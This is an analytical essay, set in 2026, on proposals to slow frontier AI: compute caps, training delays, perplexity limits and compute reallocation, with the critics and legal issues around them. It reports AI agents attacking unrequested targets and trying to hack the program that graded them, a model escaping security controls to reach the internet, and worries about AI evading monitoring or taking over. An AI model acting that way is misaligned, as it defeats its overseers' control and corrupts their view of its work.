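| 2 | 9× | $70 million | $100 million |
| 3 | 27× | $16 million | $28 million |

After three years, a fairly small company could afford what only a very large one can afford now. Slower chips would delay this a little, but most of the drop in cost comes from better algorithms. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the cost after three years would be about $420,000.

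A regulator could keep lowering the cap. Suppose it wants to hold AI at the level that $10^{26}$ operations can reach today, so it cuts the limit to a third each year. A gaming graphics card that does $10^{14}$ operations a second gets through about $3 \times 10^{21}$ in a year, and later cards will do more. If cards improve as fast as AI chips, the falling cap meets the rising card after

$$\frac{\ln\left(10^{26} / (3 \times 10^{21})\right)}{\ln(3 \times 1.49)} \approx 7 \text{ years},$$

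or about four years if algorithms improve tenfold a year. From then on, enforcing the cap would mean watching what people do on their home computers. Halving the pace of hardware improvement would put this off by only about a year. These dates may be too early, because some algorithmic gains appear only in large training runs and would be no use to someone with a single card. Still, a cap that holds AI's capabilities steady can spare ordinary computing for some years but probably not for decades.

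### The letter and the two essays

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter that, according to the AI Futures Project, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI development. The letter left open when those tools should be used. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists Amodei and several chief scientists among the signers. It also lists the complaints that followed, including that the industry was asking the government to stop work that the industry could in theory stop on its own.

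Amodei went further in September, when his first essay on pacing gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

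The essay proposed that independent evaluators first work inside each AI company, with roughly the access of an employee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, followed by an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI separately delayed training its most powerful models that month, after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet without permission.

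*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turns the plan into an outline for a law. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit both recursive self-improvement and the general pace of frontier AI development. Amodei still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks an authoritarian state might then build advanced AI first.

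He also announced two voluntary steps. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. It has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to better protect its models against theft and improve their alignment (how well an AI's behaviour matches what people intend). Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident prompted the delay.

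Neither step affects anyone's phone or laptop. Customers can go on using Anthropic's existing models, and the company's chips stay busy.

### What a waiting period delays

A 14-day wait delays progress by less than 14 days, because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose a new model makes research $s$ times as fast as the old one did. In a wait of $w$ days, researchers using the old model do work that would have taken them $w/s$ days with the new one, so they lose

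$$w\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right) \text{ days}$$

for each new model. If $s$ is 1.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, a 14-day wait costs 4.7 days, and six generations of models cost four weeks.

The AI Futures Project got a similar result from a much more detailed model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that if Anthropic's wait applied throughout the takeoff, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to set a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland expects this to delay the first milestone by about 2 months and the second by about 3.5 to 5 months. These estimated delays are all medians of very wide ranges.

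A waiting period stays effective for longer than a compute cap because cheaper chips and better algorithms don't shorten 60 days. It also has more effect the more AI speeds up research: the company loses a third of the wait at $s = 1.5$ and nine tenths at $s = 10$. The AI Futures Project likes this because the rule would slow companies only a little if recursive self-improvement turns out to be slow, so sceptics have less reason to oppose it. In August it suggested a much longer version, in which companies could use only models at least nine months old for AI research.

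The main weakness of a legal wait is the difficulty of deciding which models it covers. Lifland generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. But a company that updates its model every week could argue that no single update is a significant advance. Evaluators also have to tell whether a model is helping with capabilities research, which is hard when the same model writes code for everyone at the company.

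Lifland's modelling estimates that the six-week delay in pre-training slows AI by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, and the eventual training run will benefit from those improvements. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wonders whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pre-training and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway, which outsiders can't easily check. But Anthropic's stated aim was better security and alignment, and if it achieves that, the delay could be worth far more than two or three days.

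### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI has proposed limiting a property of the finished model instead of the computation that goes into it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. If the model gave probability $p_i$ to the token that actually came next at position $i$ in a text of $N$ tokens, then

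$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

AI researchers also call this quantity the pre-training loss. A perfect predictor would score 0, and one that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities to appear at a loss between about 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the main proposal, in which developers would agree on a limit and not cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet some concrete goal. That goal might be a replacement for today's practice of reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

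The advantage of a perplexity limit over a compute cap is that better algorithms can't weaken it. A developer who finds a way to reach the same perplexity with a tenth of the computation still has to stop at the same point. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who prefers perplexity to computation for this reason, since greater efficiency seems to account for a large part of AI's recent acceleration. The limit would also leave ordinary computing alone.

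However, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that perplexity misses everything a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which it practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese news report, gives his figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pre-training loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a perplexity limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

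OpenAI's data also suggest this. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025, including the first models that reason at length. Pre-training has improved quickly since then, so such a limit would do more now. But Kaplan also objects that companies could respond by moving effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to teach models unintended behavior. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

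Kaplan also argues that a company could cheat at almost no cost by changing its training so that the measured loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable. Even without cheating, companies' figures are hard to compare. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two equally good models read the same 1,000 words, and each has a total loss of 1,000. If one company splits the text into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their models score 0.77 and 0.59 per token, and the second appears to have passed a limit of 0.68. Regulators could fix this by giving every model the same secret text and dividing the total loss by the number of letters, but companies could still cheat.

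Kaplan is willing to keep perplexity as one measure, but would add the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Using several measures seems better than relying on any single number, though it gives companies more to argue about when a model exceeds one limit but not another.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but they don't yet propose a first limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want labs to show adequate safeguards before each increase in capability. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying "there are no limits".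 That is harsh, but a limit that rises once safeguards are good enough is only as strict as whoever judges the safeguards, and OpenAI has not settled who that would be.

### Moving computation out of research

The AI Futures Project would let companies keep all their chips but use fewer of them to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how this could work:

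1. *Logging.* The company records every job its chips run, with the user, the type of chip and the number of hours.
2. *Classification.* It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, then sorts the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. Capabilities research includes training stronger models, testing better algorithms, preparing data, and any work that helps both safety and capabilities.
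3. *Disclosure.* It publishes the share going to each use, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of a random sample of the projects it has counted as something other than capabilities research.
4. *Audit.* An outside auditor checks the records.
5. *Reallocation.* The company keeps capabilities research below an agreed share of its computing, and uses the rest to serve customers or study safety.

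They illustrate the plan with an invented company that cuts capabilities research to 20% of its computing.

| Use of the company's computing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer data used in training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Safety and other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Larsen and Dean estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. They call the estimate rough and are not very confident in any detail of the plan. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to prepare something more lasting.

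The estimate seems to depend on the intelligence explosion being close. A cut from 66% to 15% leaves researchers with less than a quarter of the computing they had. Forethought's formula for research bottlenecks implies that, with the same number of researchers, capabilities research would run at 43 to 48% of its normal pace for values of $\rho$ between −0.4 and 0. At that pace, work that would have taken about ten months takes about a year longer. If the intelligence explosion were three years away, the same cap would delay it by more than three years, though this ignores the extra chips companies would have by then. The cap also has to start on time, and it has to apply to every leading company, because any company outside it would reach the intelligence explosion first.

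A cap on the share of a company's computing used for research also gets weaker as the company's total computing grows. If the total grows 2.5-fold a year, roughly the industry's present pace, 15% of it will equal today's 66% share in absolute terms after about 19 months. Halving the pace of hardware improvement would extend that to about two years. To hold research computing at its initial level under the cap, regulators would have to lower the cap from 15% to 6% after one year and 2.4% after two.

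Auditors might not be able to check a cap that low. On the plan's website, Dean and Larsen warn that their basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat, which could, for example, hide research on outside computers or label capabilities work as something else. With extra measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing, a company with a 15% cap might be using 21%, and a cap of 2.4% would be smaller than the error. So the plan looks workable for the year or two its designers want, but not for much longer without better auditing.

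In August the AI Futures Project pointed out another weakness of any constant share. Most of the time it gains comes early, when AI is less capable. An extra month is worth more later, when mistakes are more dangerous and better AI systems can help with safety research. In principle, requiring a company to show that its next step is safe would put the delay where it matters most. But the project has since decided that such rules depend too much on risk assessments that nobody yet knows how to do well.

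Of all these measures, reallocation helps current AI users most. In the example, computing for customers rises about two and a half times, so companies could serve more people or charge less. Phones would not get cheaper, because AI companies would still buy as many memory chips. If companies decided that a smaller research budget made new data centres less worthwhile, memory would get cheaper, but chipmakers would also have less money to develop the next generation of chips.

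### Too slow or not slow enough

Some critics think these proposals are far too small. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compared Amodei's first essay to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changes the 50 to 85. He assumes that Anthropic will build six more generations of models before it loses control, and that no work goes on during the 14-day wait for each one, which adds 84 days in total. Lifland's estimate of two to four weeks is lower because he allows for work done during the waits.

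Häggström wants Anthropic to stop regardless of what its rivals do. Lifland also wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, but mainly to buy time and show China that the United States is serious about an agreement. If talks failed, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, much longer than the American lead, so he sees no way to do it without China.

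Other people think even small delays do too much harm. Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is an eighth to a quarter of the lead over Chinese models. He thinks the United States can still take reasonable precautions because it has other ways to hold China back. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, although he considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

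A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives the usual argument against stopping alone. If things have about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60% when someone else does, Anthropic would make everyone less safe by stopping. The 80% is based on Amodei's estimates of a roughly 15 to 25% chance of disaster, but the 60% is only a supposition. The comparison also assumes that others would build advanced AI just as fast if Anthropic stopped, yet Amodei concedes that a company at the front speeds up the whole field. If Anthropic's departure delayed advanced AI by a year, the 60% might rise to 80% or more, in which case stopping would not make everyone less safe.

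Whether slowing down would help the companies already ahead, as some critics object, depends largely on the rule. A fixed compute cap holds back the biggest developers and lets smaller ones catch up. A 15% share favors the biggest, because a company with ten times as much computing as its rival keeps ten times as much for research and also has more to sell. Audits and embedded evaluators add expenses that a large company can afford more easily. None of this shows that Amodei or Altman is insincere, but it is a good reason for someone other than the leading companies to write the rules.

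### A lawsuit and 41 local votes

Companies that slow down together also face a legal risk. On 18 September 2026, the Associated Press reported, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption to allow safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the experts who answered a question on this for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to explain what companies may do.

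The suit matters more for some measures than for others. Anthropic can wait 14 days without any other company's agreement. OpenAI's common limits would require rivals to agree on how good their products may become, which is the kind of agreement antitrust law exists to prevent. A law that imposed the same limits on everyone would avoid most of the problem, because companies would be obeying the government rather than making agreements with one another. The threat of lawsuits is therefore a weak argument against pacing in general, but a fairly strong argument for pacing through legislation.

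Voters have shown they will turn down AI investment. On 3 November, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

These 40 cases are weak evidence that voters want slower AI, because the opponents in Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) mostly complain about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Pacing would do little about those problems. Under compute reallocation, an AI company would run the same buildings with the same power and water, so its neighbours would notice no difference. A company could also satisfy many of these voters by paying for its own power plant or building in another county, without slowing its research.

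Local bans are also a poor way to slow frontier AI without affecting other computing. A developer that loses one site can use another for its largest training runs and cut back on serving customers instead. The same kind of building is used to store photos and hospital records and to process card payments, so a ban broad enough to stop every AI data centre could make those services more expensive too.
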